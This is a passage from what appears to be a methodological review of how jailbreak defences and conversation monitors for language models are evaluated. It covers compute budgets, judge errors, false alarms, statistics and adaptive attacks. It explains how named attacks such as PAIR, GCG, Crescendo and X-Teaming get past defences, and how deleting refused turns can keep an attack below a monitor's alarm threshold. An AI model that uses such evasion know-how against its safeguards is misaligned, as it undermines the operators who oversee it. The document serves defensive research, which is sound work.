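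### Measuring computation instead

Target calls treat a short question to a small model and a long conversation with a large one as equal. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure the attacker's effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. A model with N parameters needs about

2NL

An attack's budget can be measured by the FLOPs used to process tokens. The total covers the target model, the attacker model and the judge, including the extra computation for attacks that use the target model's gradients. Plotting the success rate against the average total gives a risk-compute curve. Another measure is the computation needed to achieve 50% of the goals.

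Counting only target calls can hide differences in compute. On one of the paper's target models, an 8-billion-parameter model without alignment training, three attacks all achieved 100% of the goals within ten steps. Reaching 50% took 9.2 trillion FLOPs with a set of fixed templates, 11.2 trillion with PAIR, in which another model rewrites the prompt after each reply, and 59.3 trillion with GCG, which optimises a string using the model's gradients.

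They also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had further safety training, called SafeRL:

| Attack | ASR after ten steps, Qwen3-4B | ASR after ten steps, SafeRL | Trillion FLOPs to 50%, Qwen3-4B | Trillion FLOPs to 50%, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Fixed templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189.0 |

Under PAIR, the original Qwen3-4B resisted better when the attacker had little computation, but the safety-trained version, SafeRL, resisted better beyond a certain amount. This is a real example of the crossing curves of Defences X and Y. The choice of attack mattered even more, since SafeRL did worse than the original model against GCG at every level of computation.

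The absolute FLOP totals look too low. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per answer. By the formula, judging one answer takes 32 trillion FLOPs, more than the 9.2 trillion total reported for the fixed templates. The ratios between attacks fit the formula much better, so they are safer to use.

None of these attacks carries on a conversation, where the number of calls would be an even worse measure of computation. Like a monitor that rereads the transcript, a target model that rereads the history at each turn processes 16,500 tokens over ten 300-token turns, compared with 3,000 for ten separate requests. Both cases involve ten target calls, but a model with 8 billion parameters would use about 264 trillion FLOPs for the conversation and 48 trillion for the separate requests. A retry at turn ten takes ten times as much computation as one at turn one. Reusing earlier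 computations would shrink these differences.

Measuring the attack budget by computation also has flaws. He and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can calculate the computation exactly for a closed model, and that two attacks with equal FLOPs may query the target model very different numbers of times. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) adds that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as using no computation, because the work of finding them happened earlier. The same applies to stored multi-turn attacks, such as the 600 ActorBreaker queries in Wang and colleagues' guardrail study.

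Judge calls belong in the attack budget if the attacker uses the scores to decide what to send next, but not if only the experimenter uses them to count successes. For a defence around a closed model, target calls are the more practical main limit, with attacker-model calls and tokens reported alongside. Computation is a more informative measure when the attacker runs an open model on their own machines, because no operator limits the number of calls.

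### Which turns count

Every message that reaches the defended system should count against the budget, whether the model answers or refuses it or a filter blocks it.

Leaving blocked messages out of the attack budget would distort the comparison by making filters look worse. Suppose that every message has a 5% chance of success under two defences. One never blocks a message and relies on the model to refuse. The other blocks 80% of messages before they reach the model, so those that get through succeed 25% of the time. If the attacker can send ten messages, both defences have an ASR of 40%. If blocked messages don't count, the attacker can continue until ten have reached the model, and the ASR for the second defence rises to 94%.

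Excluding blocked prompts can be right when the goal is to measure the model's own safety. For that reason, Ubicloud, a cloud provider, scores models only on prompts that a provider's filter did not block, and reports the blocked prompts separately. If a filter blocks 60 of 100 attacks and 10 of the other 40 succeed, the model's ASR is 25%, but the ASR of the whole system, which is the figure needed to compare defences, is 10%.

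The same reasoning applies to backtracking. A refused turn costs a target call even if the attacker removes it from the conversation, and the operator had a chance to notice it. These rules cover the common cases:

| Event | Target calls |
|---|---|
| The model answers or refuses, and the turn stays in the history | 1 |
| The model refuses, and the attacker removes the turn | 1 |
| A filter blocks the message or the reply | 1 |
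| The attacker requests five alternative replies at once | 5 |
| The attack asks the target model for a reply without the history, to measure progress | 1 |
| The attacker's own model drafts five messages and sends one | 1, plus 5 attacker-model calls |
| A technical fault prevents any response | 0, and the experimenter repeats the call |

### When an alarm ends the attack

The consequences of an alarm can matter as much as how often alarms occur. An alarm might block one reply, end the conversation or close the account. For example, the human red-teamers' success rate against CYGNET depended on whether it included successes that came after the circuit breaker triggered.

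Ending a conversation does little to stop an attacker who can open a new one, because the conversation monitor then starts over without the earlier turns. X-Teaming and ActorBreaker already restart when a plan fails, so an alarm that ends the conversation mainly saves them some turns.

Closing the account can change the whole curve. Suppose that each attempt under Defence X has a 5% chance of success and a 20% chance of setting off an alarm before it succeeds. If the attacker can simply start a new conversation, the ASR is still 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. If the alarm stops the attacker for good, the ASR after n attempts is

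0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) × (1 − 0.75ⁿ)

which is 19% after ten attempts and never exceeds 20%. Defence X would then do about as well as Defence Y against a persistent attacker, without detecting any more attacks than before.

An experimenter can claim this benefit only if the operator would close the account in practice and could stop the attacker from opening another. With five accounts, the attacker's chance of success rises from 20% to 67%. Permanent closure also makes every false alarm more serious, because a harmless user could lose their account over one misread conversation.

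## How do judges, false alarms and sample size change the comparison?

Changing the judge can move an attack from third place to last, even when the conversations stay the same. On GPT-4o, Foot-in-the-Door had an attack success rate (ASR) of 86.8% according to its own judge, but 17.6% when three judges had to agree. A low false-alarm rate can also mislead, because a monitor with a 1% rate may still be wrong in more than nine of every ten alarms. Many published gaps between defences are small enough to be due to chance.

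### One set of conversations, three judges

In the larger-budget runs from the previous section, Zhang and colleagues first scored each attack with its own judge. They then rescored the same outputs, requiring three judges to agree. Two of the judges answer yes or no, and the third scores harm from 1 to 5. The last column of the table shows the results when the attack is also limited to ten interactions.

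| Attack on GPT-4o | Own judge, up to 50 interactions | Three judges, up to 50 interactions | Three judges, up to 10 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moves from fourth place to first when every attack has the same budget and judges. It also ranks first on both Llama models, but X-Teaming leads on GPT-5, with 25.2% to Crescendo's 18.3%.

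The three-judge figures may be too low for some attacks. An attack usually stops when its own judge marks an answer as a success, so a lenient judge can stop it at a weak answer that more turns might have improved. Requiring all three judges to agree also discards some real successes. If each judge independently recognised 90% of them, all three would agree on only 73%.

### Partial answers and answers in pieces

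A multi-turn attack often ends with a partial answer. Suppose an undefended model gives 60 full answers, 20 partial answers and 20 refusals on 100 goals, and a defence changes this to 20 full answers, 60 partial answers and 20 refusals. The measured ASR falls from 60% to 20% if the judge counts only full answers as successes, but stays at 80% if it also counts partial answers.

Published studies set different thresholds for a successful attack. X-Teaming counts only the top score of 5. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) counts any answer that people rated 3 or higher, which includes incomplete instructions with heavy caveats.

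A judge that reads only the latest reply can also miss an answer that arrives in pieces. If the user in the earlier example stops after turn 3, this judge records a failed attack even though the attacker has every part of the forbidden text G. A filter that blocks only the complete text would then appear to work perfectly. Giving the judge the whole conversation fixes this, but the judge might attribute the attacker's text to the model. It would be safer to show the judge all the model's replies and ask whether together they fulfil the attacker's goal.

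### When the judge is also the defence

If the same guard model filters the replies and judges the attacks, using the same text and threshold, the ASR is zero by construction, because a successful attack would need a reply that the guard labels safe as a filter and unsafe as a judge.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose an undefended model gives harmful replies for 50 of 100 goals. Guard A detects 30 of them, and Guard B detects 40, including 24 of the 30 that Guard A detects.

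| Filter | True ASR | ASR with Guard A as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 20% | 0% |
| Guard B | 10% | 6% |

Guard B looks worse even though it lets through half as many harmful replies. The problem is milder when the judge and the defence are different models trained on the same labels, but they will probably still miss some of the same things.

Gong and colleagues used Llama Guard both to select training examples for D-Judge and as a competing defence. This overlap doesn't make their main result circular, because the judge in those tests was apparently GPT-4o, and they scored the target model's original reply rather than D-Judge's rewrite. Across 13 other judge set-ups, 45% to 70% of D-Judge's rewrites passed the check of their meaning but still received a higher harm score, so judges' scores evidently depend on wording as well as content.

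### How often judges are wrong

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers from HarmBench. One was the HarmBench classifier, and the other three were small chat models given a short grading instruction. The last column follows from Gao's other figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Answers labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
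| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The same answers would therefore give an ASR anywhere from 3% to 53%. Adding a refusal sentence before a harmful answer reversed 39% to 88% of the chat models' correct verdicts, but under 1% of the classifier's. Chat-model judges could therefore overrate a defence that makes the model open with a refusal and then comply. Gao did not tune the grading instruction or test a large commercial model, so judges such as GPT-4o may do much better.

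Schwinn and colleagues report worse results for the HarmBench classifier. They collected 6,642 human labels and tested four judges, including this classifier and Llama Guard 3. On a balanced sample, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests. However, people labelled only answers that another judge had marked as harmful. This excludes most plain refusals, so the judges would score higher on a typical mix of answers.

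The study also weakens the case for relying on agreement between judges, because for several behaviours they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. So although Zhang and colleagues' rule is stricter than a single judge, it does not replace human labels.

Schwinn and colleagues did not test defended models, whose answers may confuse judges in new ways. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of combined defences, compared four candidate judges with human labels, using attacks run both with and without defences.

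### How judge errors change a comparison

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of these errors. Let α be the true ASR, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

reported ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured ASR is still 46% for the first system and 60% for the second if the judge's TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on the first, and 90% and 30% on the second. The same could happen when comparing two defences on one model.

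False positives matter most when a defence works well. Gao's figures imply an FPR of about 16% for the HarmBench classifier. If a defence had a true ASR of 5%, the reported ASR would be

0.974 × 5% + 0.16 × 95% ≈ 20%

and about three-quarters of the apparent successes would be errors. Gao and Schwinn and colleagues both suggest multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. With Gao's 83.5%, that would still give 17%, because precision falls as real successes become rarer. Rearranging the formula works better:

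α = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The error rates have to come from answers given under the same defence. The classifier's false positive rate would probably be below 16% if most failed attacks ended in a plain refusal.

A large attack budget makes false alarms more likely. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies and scores 50 of them per goal, it will report a success for about 40% of the goals that the attack never reached, assuming independent errors. People can correct this with fairly little work by reading the answers that the judge accepted. A run on 159 goals produces at most 159 of these answers if it stops working on each goal once the judge accepts one.

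### Equal cost to harmless users

An operator can lower almost any filter's ASR by lowering its threshold. To compare defences fairly, researchers therefore need to run them all on the same harmless conversations and set each one to the same false-alarm rate before comparing ASR. Prompts and fine-tuned models have no threshold, so researchers have to choose versions that stay within that rate.

Sheta and colleagues compared detectors by setting each one to flag 10% of the real WildChat conversations. Their adapted GradSafe caught 50.8% of the human attacks when it scored one user message at a time, and 32.0% when it scored all of them together. Llama Guard 3 caught 8.4% when given groups of three user messages without the replies it would normally use.

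Thresholds chosen on one dataset don't give monitors equal false-alarm rates on another. Mishra and colleagues set theirs to catch 90% of the attacks in their synthetic data, then ran the monitors on about 1,000 real conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users shared. CRA-Net flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of them, depending on which version of the synthetic data set the threshold. The variant that relies less on the type of attack flagged none. The simple weighted sum of the three signals also flagged none, but it barely separated attacks from harmless conversations.

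### False alarms per turn and per conversation

Suppose that a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 20-turn conversation is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

To keep the false-alarm rate at 1% per conversation, the filter could flag only about 0.05% of turns. This applies whenever a single flagged turn flags the whole conversation, which is one of two methods in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026).

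False alarms tend to cluster, because a user who asks about poisons may trigger several in a row. If the average rate is 1% per turn, anywhere from 1% to 20% of 20-turn conversations could have at least one false alarm. Researchers therefore have to measure the rate on whole conversations rather than calculate it from single turns.

Conversation length can also make a useless detector look good. A detector could give every message a random score and use the highest score in the conversation. It would then score a six-message attack above a two-message harmless conversation 6/(6 + 2) = 75% of the time, which is an AUC of 0.75 with no ability to recognise harm. Most of Sheta and colleagues' synthetic conversations had two turns, whereas the ones from WildChat were length-matched, so length may explain part of the AUC of 0.98 on the synthetic conversations.

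### How many alarms are real?

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, as in the earlier example of a filter on single messages. If 10,000 conversations include ten attacks, a monitor that detects 80% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless conversations would catch eight attacks and raise about 100 false alarms.

| | Conversations | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 8 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | About 100 |
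| Total | 10,000 | About 108 |

Only 8 of the 108 alarms, or about 7%, are real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08% for half of the alarms to be real.

Published test sets hide this because they contain far more attacks. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a monitor that searches for suspicious text patterns. The monitor caught 534 of 588 attack conversations and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless ones. The table compares its results with those of the hierarchical classifier from Hu and colleagues.

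| Monitor | Attacks detected | False alarms | Real alarms in its own test | Real alarms with 10 attacks in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 90.8% | 1.2% | 82% | 7% |
| Hierarchical classifier | 92.1% | 2.8% | 96% | 3% |

In the published tests, a larger share of the hierarchical classifier's alarms were real only because attacks made up 42% of its test, compared with 6% of the other monitor's. At the same attack rate, its share is less than half as large. The harmless conversations also differed, so the table can't show which monitor is better.

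A monitor whose alarms are right 7% of the time could still serve as the first stage of a two-stage system, but closing accounts based on its alarms would punish about 12 harmless users for every attacker.

### What should a harmless test contain?

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, points out that most over-refusal tests, like XSTest, use only single prompts. Jordan also found that the classic tests were close to saturated on six recent models, which leaves little room to tell defences apart.

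Even one earlier turn can change how often a model refuses. Jordan asked nine models 60 questions, each requesting an unfavourable opinion about a type of real institution, either directly or after a harmless factual question on the same topic. All nine answered less often after the harmless question, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points.

| Model | Answered when asked directly | Answered after a harmless question |
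|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% |

Testing single prompts can therefore understate how often a model refuses in conversation. Jordan kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once, so these rates don't measure refusals in ordinary use. The effect may also differ for medical or security questions.

Real chat logs are more varied but need human labels. Sheta and colleagues found jailbreak templates among their WildChat conversations and kept them, so some of the false alarms they counted may be correct detections. Mishra and colleagues removed ShareGPT conversations that contained known unsafe keywords, which probably also removed many legitimate discussions of sensitive subjects. The pattern-matching monitor's false alarms included role-play, creative writing and questions about what AI can do.

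A good evaluation would use two harmless sets and report them separately:

- **Ordinary traffic.** A random sample of conversations shows what share of users a defence affects and supplies the false-alarm rate for the calculation above.
- **Sensitive but legitimate conversations.** A nurse might ask about overdoses and then about particular drugs, a security trainee might move from a type of flaw to its repair, or someone might want to know whether a partner is tracking their phone. These conversations should match the attacks in length and in how gradually they narrow.

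Both tests should count model refusals and filter blocks together, because the user gets no answer in either case.

The harmful goals need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A defence that refuses such prompts lowers its ASR by over-refusing.

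Showing that a monitor's false-alarm rate is close to zero also takes a large sample. If the monitor flags none of n harmless conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For a sample of 1,000 conversations, that limit is 0.3%, which would produce 30 false alarms alongside the eight real ones in the example.

### How much of a difference could be chance?

For an ASR of p measured on n goals, the approximate 95% interval is

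p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 159 goals and an attack success rate (ASR) of 40%, the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 7.6 percentage points, or roughly 32% to 48%. This interval assumes the goals are a random sample of similar goals. It doesn't cover judge errors, which can be much larger and don't shrink as the sample grows. Changing the judges moved Foot-in-the-Door's result by 69 points.

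Two defences tested on the same goals allow a more precise comparison. Here is an invented result for 159 goals:

| | Attack succeeds against B | Attack fails against B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds against A** | 44 | 20 |
| **Attack fails against A** | 4 | 91 |

The ASR is 40.3% against Defence A and 30.2% against Defence B. If we treat these as two separate samples, the difference is 10.1 points, plus or minus 10.4, so it could be chance. A paired test uses the fact that 135 goals had the same outcome under both defences. Only the other 24 can show which defence is better, and they favour B by 20 to 4. With b = 20 and c = 4, the interval for the difference is

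(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which gives 10.1 points, plus or minus 5.8. If the defences were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 650 tests. Pairing helps here because the same goals tend to be hard under both defences. If the outcomes were unrelated, the paired interval would be about as wide as the unpaired one.

Adding new goals improves precision more than repeating runs on the same goals. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines randomness in both the attack and the judge, including for Crescendo, so a single run can mislead. But Jordan, who ran every question ten times, found that most of the variation came from differences between questions. If half the variance came from differences between goals, ten runs on each of the 159 goals would narrow the interval only from ±7.6 to ±5.6 points, whereas one run on each of 1,590 different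 goals would narrow it to ±2.4.

### Five attacks on the same goals

Running five attacks on 159 goals produces 795 results, but a goal that one attack finds easy is often easy for the others too. Treating all 795 as independent would give an interval of plus or minus 3.4 points around an average ASR of 40%. If results for the same goal have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only

795 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 265

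independent results, and the interval is plus or minus 5.9 points. A better method is the cluster bootstrap, which Jordan used for repeated runs. The researcher draws goals at random, with replacement, keeps all the results for each goal together, and recalculates the difference thousands of times. The spread of those differences gives the interval.

Gong and colleagues' main table has no confidence intervals, but we can estimate which differences are too large for chance to easily explain. Qwen3Guard's 17.9-point reduction in average ASR on GPT-4o is large enough, even if the 795 results from the five attacks carried only as much information as 159 independent ones, which would give an interval of plus or minus 10.8 points. But Qwen3Guard led ProAct by only 2.0 points. Without pairing, the interval for that difference would be plus or minus 4.8 points even if all 795 results were independent,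 so we can't tell from the table which defence is better. A paired analysis might settle it for these five attacks, but it would need the result for every goal, and its conclusion would still depend on which attacks the researchers chose.

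## What changes when the attacker can react to the defence?

The result of a comparison depends on which attacks the researchers choose and how far those attacks can respond to the defence. D-Judge, the method that rewords every reply, lowers X-Teaming's attack success rate (ASR) much less when the attack ignores its scoring model's signal to stop. A test that only replayed saved messages would probably have shown no benefit, because rewording a reply can't change a message the attacker has already written.

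### Replayed, live and adaptive tests

| Test | What the experimenter does | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs saved conversations, or only the user's messages from them, through the defended system | How the defence handles known material |
| Live | Runs an existing attack, unchanged, against the defended system | Whether the defence withstands an attack that reacts to replies but wasn't built for it |
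| Adaptive | Redesigns the attack with knowledge of the defence | How much protection remains against an informed attacker who makes a stated effort |

Many papers also call live tests "adaptive". *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), for example, calls X-Teaming and a second attack adaptive, and reports that neither Llama Guard 3 nor a newer defence held up against them. Both attacks revise a message after it fails, but an attacker can do that without knowing why it failed.

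### What a replay can measure

Replay takes few resources, is repeatable, and gives every detector exactly the same text. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) makes good use of it by running one detector over saved conversations twice, first with each user message alone and then with the earlier user messages added. Adding the history cut false alarms from 51.2% to 22.0% of harmless conversations and missed attacks from 6.3% to 4.2% of attacks. These percentages fit a test with 82 harmless conversations and 142 attacks, in which case the history would have prevented 24 false alarms but caught only three more attacks.

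If a monitor doesn't change the target model's replies until it raises an alarm, a replay on the same model is accurate up to the first alarm, because until then the attacker would have received the same replies and could have sent the same messages. The replay can't show what the attacker would have done after the alarm.

Other defences change the conversation from the first turn. Suppose a safety instruction makes the model's second reply shorter in the four-turn example from the first section. The saved message at turn 3 may then ask for more detail on something the reply never mentioned. If the attack fails, this mismatch may be the cause. Replaying the saved replies as well would remove the mismatch but fill the history with helpful answers that the defended model might never have given.

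*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens on ordinary assistance tasks when a model is given the user messages from another model's conversation. The test used cases where one model had passed a task and the other had failed it. Failing models given the passing model's user messages then passed in 45.8% of cases, and passing models given the failing model's user messages then failed in 54.2%. When models were given the user messages from their own earlier conversations, only 3.6% of results changed. Overall pass rates gave little sign of the problem, at 35.0% with replayed messages and 36.5% with live conversations.

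These tasks were not jailbreaks, and the percentages suggest only 48 cases in each direction. But adding a defence can change a model's replies as much as switching models does, so messages saved from the undefended model may distort the result in the same way.

A replay of stored queries needs its own undefended run as a baseline. ActorBreaker's stored queries, for example, had a much lower ASR than the live attack on the same undefended model. Comparing a defended replay with the live attack's undefended ASR would credit the defence with a drop it didn't cause.

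Replay should distort an attack less if the attacker planned the messages in advance, as in ActorBreaker. But even the planned attacks revise messages after a refusal, which a replay cannot do.

### What each response tells the attacker

In a live test, the defence also controls what the attacker can learn:

| Response | What the attacker learns | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declined this message after this history, and perhaps why | It can reword the message or backtrack |
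| Visible block | A filter or monitor intervened | It can retry, and can tell the filter from the model |
| Silent alarm | Nothing at the time | It continues as before |
| Rewritten reply | The content of the answer, in wording that may mislead a scorer | It may stop too early or choose a worse next message |

A visible block withholds the answer but lets the attacker see whether each attempt was caught. A silent alarm doesn't reveal this, but if it only notifies the operator's staff, the attacker still receives the answer and the ASR doesn't change. Researchers have to judge this kind of alarm by its detection rate and timing.

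An attack program may also have no rule for handling a block notice. If it treats the notice as an ordinary reply and wastes its remaining turns, the filter will seem more effective than it is. The experimenter should therefore state how the attack interprets each response.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) argues that an attacker who sees only the output cannot tell from an ordinary-looking answer whether the attack worked. That study concerns prompt injection, in which text from an outside source is meant to redirect a model. A person attempting a jailbreak usually knows more, because they want the answer itself and can read it. They may recognise a useless answer that an automatic scorer has marked as a success.

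### Does the monitor remember removed turns?

When an attacker backtracks, a conversation monitor may or may not keep a record of the removed turn. That choice can decide the result. Here is an invented attack on the cumulative-sum monitor described earlier, with the same alarm threshold of 2.5:

| Target call | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Answer | Answer | Refusal, removed | Answer | Refusal, removed | Harmful answer |
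| Increment | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sum if the monitor keeps removed turns | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | **3.3** | – |
| Sum if it forgets them | 0.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The alarm goes off at the fifth call, before the harmful answer, if the monitor has a full record, but otherwise it never goes off. If a paper mentions only "a conversation monitor", readers can't tell which of these systems it tested.

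An attack program can hide a refusal from the monitor by accident. If the program deletes the refused turn and sends the shortened history with its next call, a monitor that reads only this history cannot see the refusal. An operator could keep a separate log but would have to recognise the new conversation as a branch of the old one. Li and colleagues point out that the monitor has to preserve the links between branches, because each branch can look ordinary on its own.

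Keeping a full record also affects harmless users, because they edit their questions and ask for new replies. Someone who rewords an awkward question four times could add to the sum each time. The false-alarm test therefore needs harmless conversations that include the discarded versions.

Some monitors keep records across conversations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compares a record of each user's latest messages with one that holds up to 30 of their most suspicious messages. The second record can retain an old suspicious message even after many harmless ones.

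*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports a moderate benefit from linking related conversations. A monitor that linked them caught 81.1% to 87.2% of attack campaigns, compared with 75.0% for a standard monitor. It wrongly flagged 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations, compared with 2.7% for the standard monitor. The campaigns were cyberattacks spread over many conversations, so the figures don't measure the benefit of remembering removed turns.

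### D-Judge against changed attackers

Gong and colleagues tested D-Judge against several versions of X-Teaming. Some changed how the attack used its scoring model, and others replaced that model or its scoring scale.

| Change to X-Teaming | ASR, undefended | ASR, D-Judge | Successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 17.0% | 77% |
| Scorer warned that replies may be reworded | 72.2% | 17.0% | 76% |
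| No stop at the top score | 73.0% | 30.8% | 58% |
| Four-point scale, GPT-4o as scorer | 51.6% | 6.4% | 88% |
| Four-point scale, Gemini-3-Flash as scorer | 59.8% | 25.3% | 58% |
| Four-point scale, GPT-5.4 as scorer | 65.2% | 34.8% | 47% |

Warning the scorer made almost no difference, but removing the stopping rule eliminated about a quarter of D-Judge's 56-point reduction. Gong and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from scores that level off near the top and no longer help the attack choose its next message.

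The 30.8% figure may be too low. Gong and colleagues judge success by the attack's final reply. If they did the same here, an attack that reached its goal and then continued to a weaker answer would count as a failure.

Replacing the scorer with GPT-5.4 weakened D-Judge even more than removing the stopping rule did. D-Judge does work with different scorers, as Gong and colleagues argue from these results, but how well it works depends heavily on which scorer the attacker chooses. Their main tests don't combine the GPT-5.4 scorer with the removal of the stopping rule, and doing both could raise the ASR further.

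They also trained a reversed version that makes replies look less harmful. X-Teaming's attack success rate against it was 34.8%, and the average number of refinement steps rose from 7.56 to 10.44. This version seems to work partly by prolonging the search, so a larger attack budget might weaken it.

Gong and colleagues say D-Judge is unlikely to remain effective if attackers prepare their messages on other models, without feedback from the defended system. This is the most serious limitation, and they don't measure it. An attacker who understood D-Judge would have reason to react less to its responses, so a fixed attack could be a harder test of this defence than one that adapts.

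### The case for adaptive tests, and for fixed ones

Once researchers publish a defence, attackers can study it and choose the approach it handles worst. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The paper cautions that its figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences.

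*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on a set of prompt-injection defences. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack on each defence had an average ASR of 21.7%, and the most successful adaptive attack averaged 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks had an adaptive ASR of up to 50.0%. However, the fixed tests used 420 cases and the adaptive tests used a subset of 40 vulnerable ones, so the choice of cases may explain some of the gap.

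Fixed attacks let other researchers repeat the test exactly, and using the same messages against every defence allows a paired comparison. The result of an adaptive attack depends on the skill of whoever redesigned it, so two teams could get very different rates for the same defence.

Fixed attacks may also resemble ordinary misuse. Li and colleagues note that these attacks are simple and reproducible but recover poorly once the model resists. Many casual users may likewise copy a known jailbreak and give up when it fails. None of these studies compares its attacks with records of real misuse, so the resemblance is plausible but untested here. It is also much less reassuring when a single success could cause serious harm, because one determined attacker would be enough.

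### Equal adaptation effort

An adaptive test can make a comparison less fair if the researchers adapt the attack to only one of the defences. These invented results show how much this can matter:

| How the researchers adapt the attack | ASR, new defence | ASR, baseline | Lead of the new defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| To the baseline only | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
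| To the new defence only | 45% | 35% | −10 points |
| Separately to each | 45% | 50% | 5 points |

Gong and colleagues changed the attack to test D-Judge, but their main table gives the baselines' results only for the unchanged attack. ProAct also relies on making the attack stop early, so removing the attack's stopping rule might raise ProAct's ASR too. ProAct's 43.0% was measured against the unchanged X-Teaming, so comparing it with D-Judge's 30.8% could understate D-Judge's lead.

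Equal adaptation effort means giving the attacker the same information about each defence, the same practice goals, and the same number of calls to the target model and rounds of redesign. It also means using the same attacker model and, if people redesign the attack, the same working time.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) assumes the attacker knows each defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but can't access its weights. The attacker can query the defended system for up to ten rounds, and nothing learned from one defence carries over to another.

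*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) applies a similar principle to attacks on AI agents. The researchers first created attacks iteratively without a guard, then reran the process against the finished guard with the same sample budget and three rounds of refinement. The ASR fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on privacy and data flow, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for the hardest category. The attacker's effort was the same with and without the guard, so it can't explain these reductions.

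Some defences are harder to break than others, even when the attacker puts equal effort into each. Ten rounds might be enough to find the weakness of a two-sentence instruction but not of a system with several components. Researchers can check for this by reporting the ASR after each round. If it is still rising in the last round, the test probably ended too soon.

Researchers should keep the practice goals separate from the test goals, for the same reason that they separate training and test data. If the redesigned attack does worse than the original, they should report the original's higher ASR as the defence's result, because a real attacker could still use the original attack. They should also try the same number of attacks on each defence, since the highest of ten results tends to exceed the highest of two by chance alone.
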